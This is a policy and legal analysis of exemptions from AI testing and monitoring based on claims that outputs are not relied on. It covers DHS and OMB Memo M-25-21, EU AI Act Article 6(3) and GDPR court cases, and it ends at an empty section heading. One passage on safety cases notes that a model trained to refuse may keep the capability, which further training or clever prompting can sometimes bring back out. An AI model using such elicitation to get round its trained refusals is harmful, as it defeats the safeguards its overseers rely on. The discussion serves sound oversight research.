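# Exempting AI from monitoring or evaluation on the claim that a capability is not relied on

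## What it means to say a capability is not relied on

Many rules that require an organisation to test or monitor an AI system also contain an exemption. If the organisation that builds or uses the system states in writing that nothing important depends on what the system does, some or all of the testing and monitoring is no longer required. These exemptions appear in European AI law, the rules for US federal agencies, New York City's law on hiring tools and the regulation of medical software.

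The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made such a statement in July 2026 about the Consular Consolidated Database, a tool listed in its public inventory of AI uses. Immigration officers use the tool to screen visa applications, and it draws on facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS removed it from the "high-impact" category on the grounds that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision or action and that it serves as an advanced search function, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

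The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which governs federal agencies' use of AI, classifies a tool as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has a significant, material, binding or legal effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact tool before deploying it, write an impact assessment and have an independent reviewer examine it, monitor the tool for harm once it is running, train the operators, and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. DHS's statement released the agency from these duties for this tool.

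DHS's statement may be true. An officer might treat a face match as one lead among many and read the whole file anyway. Or she might refuse nearly everyone the tool flags. The wording fits both cases, so we would need other evidence to know which is happening.

### Terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not it does it in a given use. *Reliance* means that a result depends on a capability or an output, so removing that capability or output would change the result. A *non-reliance claim* is a written statement that no such dependence exists, offered as a reason for less scrutiny. *Evaluation* is testing a system, including through audits, before use or at fixed points during use. *Monitoring* is ongoing observation of a system in use. A *developer* builds a system, and a *deployer* uses it in its own work.

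An *exemption* is a release from a duty that would otherwise apply. A rule can exempt a system through an express exception, a waiver, or a definition too narrow to include it. The DHS claim depends on a definition, because a tool is not "high-impact" if its output is not a principal basis for anything.

Reliance is easy to confuse with trust. Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies of people who take advice from AI systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. It notes that someone may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. An officer's sincere statement that she does not trust the face match is therefore weak evidence about whether her decisions depend on it.

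### Five claims that sound alike

"We do not rely on it" can mean at least five things. Suppose a search tool for visa files comes with a face-matching function, and its deployer wants an exemption.

| What the deployer might mean | In the example | Evidence the claim would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capability is absent | The tool cannot match faces | Tests in which skilled people try hard to make it match faces, and fail |
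| The capability is switched off | The tool could match faces, but the deployer has disabled the function | Inspection of the settings, attempts to get round the block, a record of who can lift it |
| The capability is present but unused | The function is on, but no officer opens it | Complete usage logs for the whole period |
| The capability is used but does not decide the result | Officers look at the matches and would decide the same way without them | A comparison of decisions with and without the matches |
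| The capability is used but the safety argument gives it no credit | The matches catch some fraud, but the deployer's case that its screening is safe counts none of it | The same case worked through without the matches, and a check that the matches do no harm of their own |

Research on safety cases has gone furthest in separating an absent capability from a disabled one. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an advanced model, based on an "inability" argument that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes evaluation results and the script that produced them, a report by outside testers who attack the model, and a forecast of how far later enhancements could raise its abilities. The sketch allows a margin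 for one year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

A disabled capability needs a different argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts inability with "control", where the system has the ability to cause harm and something holds it back, and with "trustworthiness", where the system has the ability and the developer argues that it will not use it. An argument from control needs extra premises. In the example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the developer must also show that nobody will modify the system to free the capability or steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, with which a thief could run the model without the block). The same paper groups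 trained refusal with inability, which seems generous. For the purposes of an exemption, trained refusal is closer to a disabled capability, because a model that has learned to decline a request may still be able to carry it out, and further training or a clever prompt can sometimes bring the ability out again.

Non-use is hard to document without monitoring. A log can show that no officer opened the face-matching function last year, but keeping that log is a form of monitoring. A deployer who is exempted from monitoring on a claim of non-use therefore gives up the evidence for that claim.

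DHS made a different claim about its database. It concedes that officers use the output but denies that the output is a principal basis for their decisions. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act similarly exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Only a comparison of decisions can test this kind of claim, because settings and logs provide little evidence about it.

The remaining claim is that a capability gets no credit in a safety argument. Engineers make this claim when they deliberately leave a safeguard out of their reasoning. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes an AI assistant that watches how customers use the model and flags suspected violations to staff. If the conclusion of the developer's argument would still follow without the assistant, the developer might propose that nobody needs to test how well it flags violations, since whatever it catches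 is a bonus. That can be sound, even cautious, but it concerns the argument and leaves open what the assistant does in practice. An assistant that sends staff too many false alarms could make them slower to notice a real attack.

### Who or what does the relying

A claim that "nobody relies on" a capability is incomplete until its author specifies who or what might rely on it. This could be a model, a person or a safety argument, and a test designed for one of them provides little evidence about the others.

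A model can itself rely on one of its capabilities. A language model may answer a hard question by writing out intermediate steps, or it may do part of the work in internal computation that never appears as text. If a developer claims that the model does not need the unwritten part, researchers would have to test this by interfering with the written steps or the internal computation and seeing whether the answers change. A survey of users could not check the claim, because it is about how the model works.

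Whether a person, such as an officer, recruiter or doctor, relies on an AI output can be seen in their decisions. A safety argument relies on a safeguard logically, so a reviewer tests for reliance by removing the safeguard from the premises and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

Confusion is most likely over *human review*, in which a person with the information, time and authority to decide otherwise examines an AI output. A deployer may say that it does not rely on the AI because a person reviews every output. That may be true of its decisions, but the argument for the exemption then depends on the reviewer instead of the software. If a regulator accepts the argument without asking how the reviewer works, the exemption rests on a review process that the regulator has not tested. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy publication, concluded that DHS had done something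 similar under the 2024 rules that preceded Memo 25-21. The department appeared to treat a tool as having no impact on rights if a human reviewed its output. Memo 25-21 leaves less room for this, since an agency can classify a use as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

### The removal test

The definition of reliance suggests a test, which is to remove or alter the capability or output, keep everything else the same, and measure how the result changes. For a single decision, D(1) is what staff decide after seeing the AI output, and D(0) is what they would decide without it. The output made a difference if D(1) and D(0) differ. Nobody can observe both under the same conditions, because an official who has seen the output can't go back to deciding as if they hadn't. Testers therefore compare groups of similar cases, or ask people to decide once before they see the output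 and again afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison is necessary. A tool scores 1,000 job applicants and sorts them into "invite" and "reject". Staff see its verdicts and make the same choice in 950 cases. If most applications are clear-cut and the same staff would have matched the tool in 940 cases unaided, the tool changed at least 10 decisions. If they would have matched it in only 700, it changed at least 250. The agreement rate is 95% either way, so it cannot show whether staff rely on the tool.

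These figures are minimums because some staff may switch towards the tool while others, out of suspicion or irritation, switch away from it, and these changes cancel in the totals. With 940 unaided matches, staff disagree with the tool in 60 cases without it and in 50 cases with it. If no applicant is in both groups, the tool changed 110 decisions, which is the maximum. With 700 unaided matches, the maximum is 350.

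Researchers who study AI advice have met this problem and deal with it by looking only at disagreements. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the system, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. If nobody moves away from the tool in the hiring example, the switch fraction is 10 out of 60 (17%) in the first scenario and 250 out of 300 (83%) in the second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the restriction into their definition:

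reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation, given that AI's recommendation ≠ person's own judgement)

Where the person and the AI agree from the start, the quantity has no value at all.

This measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, which is slightly different from how many results the AI changes. If disagreements are rare, a tool that changes people's minds in five out of six of them still changes very few results, and an exemption will usually depend on the number of changed results. The definition also assumes that the person forms a judgement before consulting the AI, but many workplaces show the AI's score first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a method for data without a first judgement. For each case, it measures the possible change as the share of an unaided control group that disagreed with the AI, and the actual change as the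 difference between that group's average decision and the advised group's. The method records an acceptance rate of zero when people move away from the AI's answer. That makes sense in a study of advice-taking, but it would be a mistake in a test of non-reliance, since a recruiter who rejects an applicant *because* the tool favoured her has still let the tool change the result.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a removal test on real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can go free on a signature. A scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, rates the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had the recommendation for every case but gave it to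 the judge only in a random selection. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 hearings without it and 75.5% of the 948 hearings with it. The gap is about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true net effect could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 10.

Someone who saw only the 75.5% figure might conclude that the tool decides three in four bail hearings, but most of that agreement would have occurred without it. For example, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who received the recommendations "follow" them 70% of the time. That is almost exactly the agreement rate in the trial's own table for hearings where the judge never saw the recommendations.

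The result a deployer measures also matters. In the trial, the recommendations changed some decisions but did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. A deployer that measured only accuracy could report that the tool had no effect, even though some people received a different bail decision because of it.

A removal test does not by itself settle whether an exemption is deserved. If removing a component changes ten decisions in 1,000, that might be tolerable in sorting job applications but not in deportation cases, so the rule has to set the threshold. The phrase "a principal basis" does not specify one. Just Security reads it as covering any important factor in a decision, even one that is not the predominant reason. The test can also wrongly indicate that a component is not relied on when another backs it up, since either can do the job if the other is removed.

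### The case for and against such exemptions

Testing takes people and money, and many uses of AI in a large organisation carry little risk. FedScoop counted 51 active uses at DHS that the department listed as high-impact, 108 that it listed as not high-impact, and 46 that the rules presumed to be high-impact but the department determined were not. Extending the full duties to all 205 would require about four times as many impact assessments, independent reviews and monitoring plans, and unless the department hired more reviewers, each of the 51 would get less attention. Under Memo 25-21, which rests on this reasoning, risk management should be proportionate to the risk that an agency anticipates from the intended use. An exemption may also make people safer, because a deployer that can avoid an audit by keeping a tool out of its decisions has a reason to do so.

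Some claims that a capability is not relied on are probably true. The bail trial found a modest influence, and *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

The main objection is that the party that gains from the claim writes it. DHS officials determined that the 46 uses were not high-impact, which spared DHS the work that high-impact uses require. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, complained that similar justifications at the Department of Health and Human Services ran to only two sentences. Tom Bowman, of the same group, told FedScoop that DHS provides less documentation as soon as it decides a system is lower risk than it first thought. An interested party can be right, but it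 can also pick whichever of the five meanings it has evidence for and let readers assume another, for instance by presenting logs of light use as proof that a function does not affect decisions. A deployer that no longer has to test also has little reason to run the one comparison that could prove it wrong.

A true claim can also go out of date. An office may read every file in January but, with a backlog and fewer staff, read only the tool's top result by June. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a similar example. An AI agent checks a woman's passport application and records that it is ready, and she then edits a required field. The check remains true of the earlier draft, but it no longer justifies acting on the new one. A non-reliance claim likewise describes only the use its author examined. Reliance can also decrease, and *Man and machine* cites evidence from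 criminal sentencing that the influence of automated recommendations fell over time.

Under Memo 25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver for a high-impact use but must recertify it every year. The officer may at any time review a determination that a use is not high-impact, but is not required to do so every year.

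## The EU exemption for AI that does not materially influence a decision

Under the US federal rules, the agency that uses a tool decides whether its staff rely on it. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the developer must decide this before any customer has used the system. For example, a company that sells software for handling job applications can exempt it from the Act's strictest rules by stating that it will not materially influence whom recruiters hire, which means predicting the behaviour of people the company does not employ.

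Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Under Article 6(2), a system intended for one of these uses is "high-risk", and its developer (the "provider" in EU law) and its deployers take on many duties. Article 6(3) lets a developer take a listed system out of that class.

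### How a listed system leaves the high-risk class

Classification starts from the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use for which the developer says the system is meant, in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If that purpose includes an Annex III use, the system is high-risk unless Article 6(3) applies. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must hold:

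- (a) the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- (b) it improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed;
- (c) it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- (d) it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The Act takes its definition of *profiling* from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her performance at work, health, finances or reliability. Predicting which people will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

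The wording leaves unclear whether "not materially influencing" is a general test that any developer may try to meet, or only the reason behind the four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the second view. A developer cannot argue that a system is harmless if it meets none of the conditions, but a system that meets one needs no separate risk assessment, though the Commission concedes that some risks may remain. Because the conditions are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, the Commission wants them read narrowly and in light of the phrase about material influence.

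Under Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and thereby on its outcome. This is close to the definition of non-reliance used so far. The four conditions, however, concern the task the developer intends the system to perform. A removal test would show whether the system has such an impact, but the Act does not require one.

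Article 6(3) releases the developers and deployers of exempt systems from several duties that apply to high-risk systems. The developer of a high-risk system must test it as part of a risk-management process, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, design the system so that people can oversee it, and confirm before sale that it meets all these requirements. After the sale, the developer must collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents. Deployers must monitor the system's operation, keep its logs, and assign competent people to oversee it. Deployers that are public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

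### How narrowly the Commission reads the conditions

The Commission illustrates a narrow procedural task with a tool for visa files. The tool may scan documents, turn them into searchable text, put them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents based on an evaluation, hides documents or labels them as less useful, suggests a next step, or comments on an applicant's credibility. The US visa database that DHS described as an advanced search function would probably fail this test. Indexing the files would be acceptable, but a facial-recognition match that points to fraud is an evaluation of a particular applicant.

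Condition (b) requires that a person has already completed an activity and reached a result, which the system then refines. Rewording a drafted text for clarity qualifies, and so does flagging contradictions in finished work. The Commission notes that the legislators chose "improve" instead of "review", so a system that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one falls outside the condition. The Commission also writes that an improvement should leave the affected person's legal and economic position unchanged. The distinction between improving and reviewing may be hard to maintain. A tool that flags an error in a benefits decision changes nothing itself, but if the official corrects the error, the claimant may receive a different amount.

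Condition (c) allows a system to do more. The recital's example is software that compares a teacher's finished grades with earlier ones and flags discrepancies, after which a person may change the grade. The safeguard is "proper human review", by which the Commission means a meaningful and comprehensive review that goes back to the material behind the first assessment. Article 6 does not require anyone to test how well that review works.

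Condition (d) covers work that comes before the assessment, such as indexing, searching and linking files. The Commission distinguishes general information from an opinion on the case, so software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines counts as preparatory. The condition does not cover software that recommends an outcome for a particular claimant, because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role.

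The European Commission does not exempt a system because a person makes the final decision, though developers sometimes argue that this makes the system low-risk. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, and human oversight is already required for high-risk systems, so a developer cannot leave the high-risk class by adding it. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. The person's role can still be evidence that one of the four conditions holds, for instance if she completes her assessment before the system runs.

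The Commission also tries to stop developers from dividing a product into parts that seem harmless separately. Suppose one module extracts data from job applications, a second compares the data with a job description and a third sorts the applications. The first module might qualify for an exemption on its own, but the Commission would assess all three together and treat the whole as high-risk. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work in linked steps. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence an individual case.

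These interpretations do not bind the courts, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what Article 6(3) means. They are also provisional, because the guidelines are still a draft. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. The Commission invited comments until 23 June, then extended the deadline to 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early October 2026.

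### CV parsing, interview scheduling and candidate ranking

The draft has its most detailed examples for recruitment, where tools with similar functions can end up in different classes.

| What the tool does | Class under the draft | The Commission's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | The function is limited and clearly defined |
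| Schedules interviews and sends reminders | Exempt | The purpose is purely logistical |
| Checks an applicant's professional membership against an official register | Exempt | The answer is a factual yes or no, and staff follow up any problem |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt | People have already completed the assessments |
| Searches CV databases and websites by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | The tool filters and identifies candidates |
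| Scores and ranks candidates | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Gives each applicant a background-risk score | High-risk | The tool profiles applicants |

An interview scheduling tool clearly qualifies for the exemption, because without it a clerk would arrange the same interviews and presumably the same people would get the jobs. A ranking tool fairly clearly does not qualify. The recruiters in the Commission's example may review and override the ranking, but a tool still counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the process, for instance by putting some applications ahead of others. Most ranking tools would be ineligible anyway because they profile the candidates.

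CV parsing is a harder case. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a nursing job and the parser fails to recognise the qualifications of 30 who trained abroad. A recruiter who searches the database for qualified nurses will not see those 30, though some might have had interviews if the recruiter had read the CVs instead. Under a removal test, an exempt parser could therefore count as influencing decisions through its errors, even though it does not evaluate applicants.

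The Commission also does not explain how much a parser's search function can do before the parser becomes high-risk. A database that recruiters search is exempt, while a tool that searches CVs by recruiters' criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. The legal ground for the parser's exemption is uncertain too, because the draft describes parsing as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d).

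Software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and the necessary qualifications. It is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, because the qualifications affect who can apply successfully.

None of these examples includes a measurement, and the draft has no numerical threshold for influence. In different passages, the Commission refers to a system that "materially" influences a decision, one that "appreciably" influences it, and a person who "significantly relies" on an output. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the recommendations raised agreement by about six decisions in 100. The draft gives no way to tell whether an effect of that size is material. The bail tool would be high-risk anyway because it profiles defendants, but a developer of document-handling software with an equally large effect would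 have no guidance.

### What the developer writes and who can check it

Before selling an exempted system, the developer must document its assessment under Article 6(4) and register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). According to the draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why Annex III covers it, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The developer can write this assessment without seeing any decisions made with the system. The Commission does not ask for test results, usage data or a comparison of decisions made with and without the system's output.

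Outsiders learn that an exemption exists through its registration. The Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to look up the exemption in the database. However, the Act puts entries for police, migration and border-control systems in a section that the public cannot read.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale in the EU, can ask the developer for the written assessment at any time. Under Article 80, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the developer was wrong, it orders the developer to bring the system into line with the high-risk rules by a set deadline. A developer faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A developer that made an honest mistake and corrects it promptly need not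 be fined. The 2024 text of Article 99 caps fines for breaching a high-risk developer's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

These powers are well suited to catching a claim that is plainly false. If a developer claims that its software performs a "narrow procedural task" but the product's manual shows that it ranks applicants, the authority can act on the manual alone. A parser that loses foreign qualifications is harder to catch, because the authority would need to know which applicants recruiters did and did not see. The developer may not have that information, and the exemption has released deployers from the duty to keep the system's logs.

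A deployer may also put an exempted system to a new use. If an employer turns a CV parser into a ranking tool, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to cooperate and hand over technical documentation. But if it has clearly specified in writing that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it is exempt from this duty too, even when a customer ignores the restriction.

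### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change Article 6(3) or 6(4), so the conditions, the profiling exclusion and the documented assessment remain.

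In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council kept it, describing it in recital 22 as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information developers must file. They also confirmed there that developers must still document their assessment before sale and that national authorities can request that documentation. The public will therefore be able to see that a developer has claimed an exemption, but in less detail than under the 2024 text.

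The Omnibus also changed who checks some systems. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility where one company or group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. If the maker of a large language model sold its own recruitment software, the AI Office would be responsible for questioning an exemption. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and order a company to retain data. It can also fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, including provisions missing from the Act's general list of offences. An order to retain data could help test a claim of no material influence, but only for decisions whose records still exist when the order arrives.

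Another amendment creates a similar exemption for AI inside regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. Under the new Article 6(1a), a component used solely for user assistance, convenience, optimisation or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a "safety component" and so does not trigger the high-risk rules by that route. But under Article 6(1b), a component whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever purpose its developer describes. Article 6(3) has no equivalent rule for a system that performs a procedural task but whose errors change decisions. The closest substitute is the Commission's advice to read Article 6(3)'s conditions in light of material influence, but that advice does not bind a court.

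### The 2023 dispute over self-classification

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no such exemption, so every system on the list was high-risk. Governments and companies objected that this would cover trivial software. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Under the Parliament's position of June 2023, a developer who thought that a listed system posed no significant risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. In the final negotiations that autumn, negotiators replaced the notification step with a list of conditions against which developers would assess their own systems.

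In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called for the exemption to be removed, arguing mainly that it would let companies subject to the law decide whether it applied to them. In October the news outlet Euractiv reported that the Parliament's legal service had criticised the conditions in an internal opinion. The lawyers reportedly thought the conditions left developers too much discretion, failed to provide legal certainty and worked against the Act's aim of controlling high-risk uses.

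Supporters of the exemption replied that automatic classification would burden tools that merely format or sort documents, and that authorities could correct a wrong classification later. The first point is persuasive for a tool such as an interview scheduler, but later correction depends on authorities discovering the error. The Parliament's earlier plan would have sent every claim to an official before the product went on sale, whereas Article 80 requires an authority to act only once it has reason to doubt the claim. The profiling exclusion in the final text answers part of the objection about discretion, because it takes the decision away from developers for many of the systems critics feared most. It does not cover tools that influence decisions without evaluating people, such as the CV parser.

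### How courts test a similar claim under privacy law

No authority has yet enforced the high-risk duties against a wrongly exempted Annex III system, because those duties do not start until December 2027. The closest record comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can try to avoid the article by claiming that another organisation or a member of its own staff, rather than its software, makes the decision.

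The EU Court of Justice examined the first version in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, and argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

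The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that, if they accepted SCHUFA's argument, the bank would be the only decision-maker, but it generally could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The agency did know, but it would have no duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, so the applicant might not get an explanation from either.

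Under the judgment, reliance depends on what recipients do with the product rather than on what its developer says about it. The only evidence of reliance is an agreement rate, though, and banks might have refused some of those applicants on their income alone. For a legal rule that protects applicants, "almost all cases" may well be enough, particularly when the bank has little other information. It would be weaker evidence in a field such as recruitment, where the people deciding can also read a CV and hold an interview.

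The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the second version in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. It said that software only flagged suspicious activity and that specialised employees then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not given the drivers a hearing. In a related ruling on drivers' requests for information, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions to Ola's automated fraud scores.

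The two Dutch courts heard much the same claim, that employees reviewed the cases, but the outcome changed when the appeal court required evidence of what the review consisted of. This test is more demanding than the paperwork under Article 6(4), which only requires the developer to describe the intended task. Article 22 is easier to avoid in another respect, because it covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A recruiter who actually examines each application can therefore take a ranking tool outside Article 22, but the tool remains high-risk under the AI Act.

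In a more recent case, reported by the National Law Review, a European data protection authority imposed a substantial fine on an unnamed company for automatically cutting people off from earning money through an online platform. The company's system deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no human reviewed the cases. The authority, which opened its investigation after 171 people complained, also found that the company had not been transparent enough. It based the fine on worldwide turnover. The company can still appeal.

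Because there was no human assessment to examine, the authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. The National Law Review's commentary suggests that routine approval of a system's recommendation would probably not have changed the outcome for the company. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that permanently suspends platform workers' accounts would also count as high-risk, because the suspension has the same effect as ending their contracts. If the system judged workers' reliability or performance from their personal data, it would be profiling them, and its developer could not use the Article 6(3) exemption even if a person reviewed the system's output.

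## US federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

When a US federal agency claims not to rely on an AI tool, it is usually describing how its own staff use the tool, so it could check the claim before making it. Memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), does not require this check. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the memo to replace a 2024 memo, M-24-10. M-25-21 was still current policy in late September 2026, when *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) analysed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tool under it.

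### What counts as a principal basis

The phrase "a principal basis" is older than the current memo. Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, defined two classes of risky AI. According to wording reproduced by the consultancy ML Strategies, AI was "rights-impacting" if an agency used its output as a principal basis for deciding or acting on the case of one particular person or organisation, and the result had legal, material, binding or similarly significant effects. According to excerpts from Federal Budget IQ, AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, with the potential to significantly affect safety.

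Memo 25-21 merges the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" classes into "high-impact" and keeps the principal-basis test. It drops the requirement that the decision concern a specific individual, which may make it easier to cover a tool that helps officers choose a neighbourhood. But it also drops the word "potential" from the safety definition, which could narrow what counts as high-impact.

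Neither definition sets a threshold. A footnote in Vought's memo adds only that an agency may use AI in a sensitive decision process without the output being a principal basis for the decision. Yet a later part of the memo lists risks that arise even if the AI "merely informs" a decision, and even if the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. By the memo's own account, then, an output can cause harm without being a principal basis, but the memo requires safeguards only when the output is one.

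Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the test makes little technical sense, because risky AI systems usually inform a person who then decides. She says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it would be much easier to determine whether a tool is part of the decision-making process. But that test would also cover document search and many other tools that rarely change a result. OMB already uses an intermediate test for AI inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list even a research tool if they use it to "control or significantly influence" a decision about individuals. That wording is closer to the EU's "materially influencing", and it would cover a tool that regularly changes decisions without being their main basis.

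Two of the safeguards that an exempt tool avoids, the impact assessment and monitoring, would help to test whether it should be exempt. In the impact assessment, the agency must support the AI's expected benefits with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare them with its existing processes. This is a first step towards comparing decisions made with and without the tool. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool then looks for gaps, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also design its monitoring to detect changes in the context of use, which might reveal growing reliance.

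### How an agency takes a listed use out of the class

The memo lists 15 categories of AI use that are presumed high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, diagnosing patients, deciding eligibility for benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption by determining in writing that the use does not meet the definition.

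The presumption is weaker than it looks because the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these categories. On a literal reading, the presumption applies only after an agency has concluded that the output is a principal basis, and an agency that thinks otherwise might not need to make a determination at all. This may have happened at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). FedScoop reported that HHS plans to have generative AI make "the first cut at scoring" essays for health-service scholarships, and the inventory does not list the tool even as presumed high-impact.

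A determination is also much easier to make than a waiver, the other way to avoid the safeguards.

| | Determination | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agency claims | The listed use does not meet the high-impact definition | Meeting a requirement would increase overall risk, or would unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Who makes it | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision |
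| Evidence the memo requires | Written documentation, with no specified content | A risk assessment specific to the system and its context |
| What it removes | All the minimum practices | One or more of them |
| When OMB sees it | On request, according to the memo's main text | Within 30 days |

The memo does not require the chief AI officer to approve a determination. DHS may go further, since the glossary of DHS AI Explorer, a website that displays the department's inventory, describes the department's chief AI officer as having reviewed each use. The memo is inconsistent about reporting to OMB. A table of duties at the end requires agencies to report determinations to OMB directly, but the main text requires them to do so only on request.

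Agencies must publish a summary of every determination and waiver, with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. OMB promised detailed instructions for these summaries. Its 2025 reporting guidance set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for publishing summaries of waivers, but gave no equivalent procedure for determinations. Its inventory fields include one for whether a use is high-impact, but none for the reason. DHS and HHS nevertheless published reasons for many of their determinations.

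Agencies had until the same date to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. A determination made before then could keep a non-compliant tool running. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. An agency might have removed a label because it had finally examined the tool properly, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new classification was wrong.

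### How many uses agencies have declared exempt

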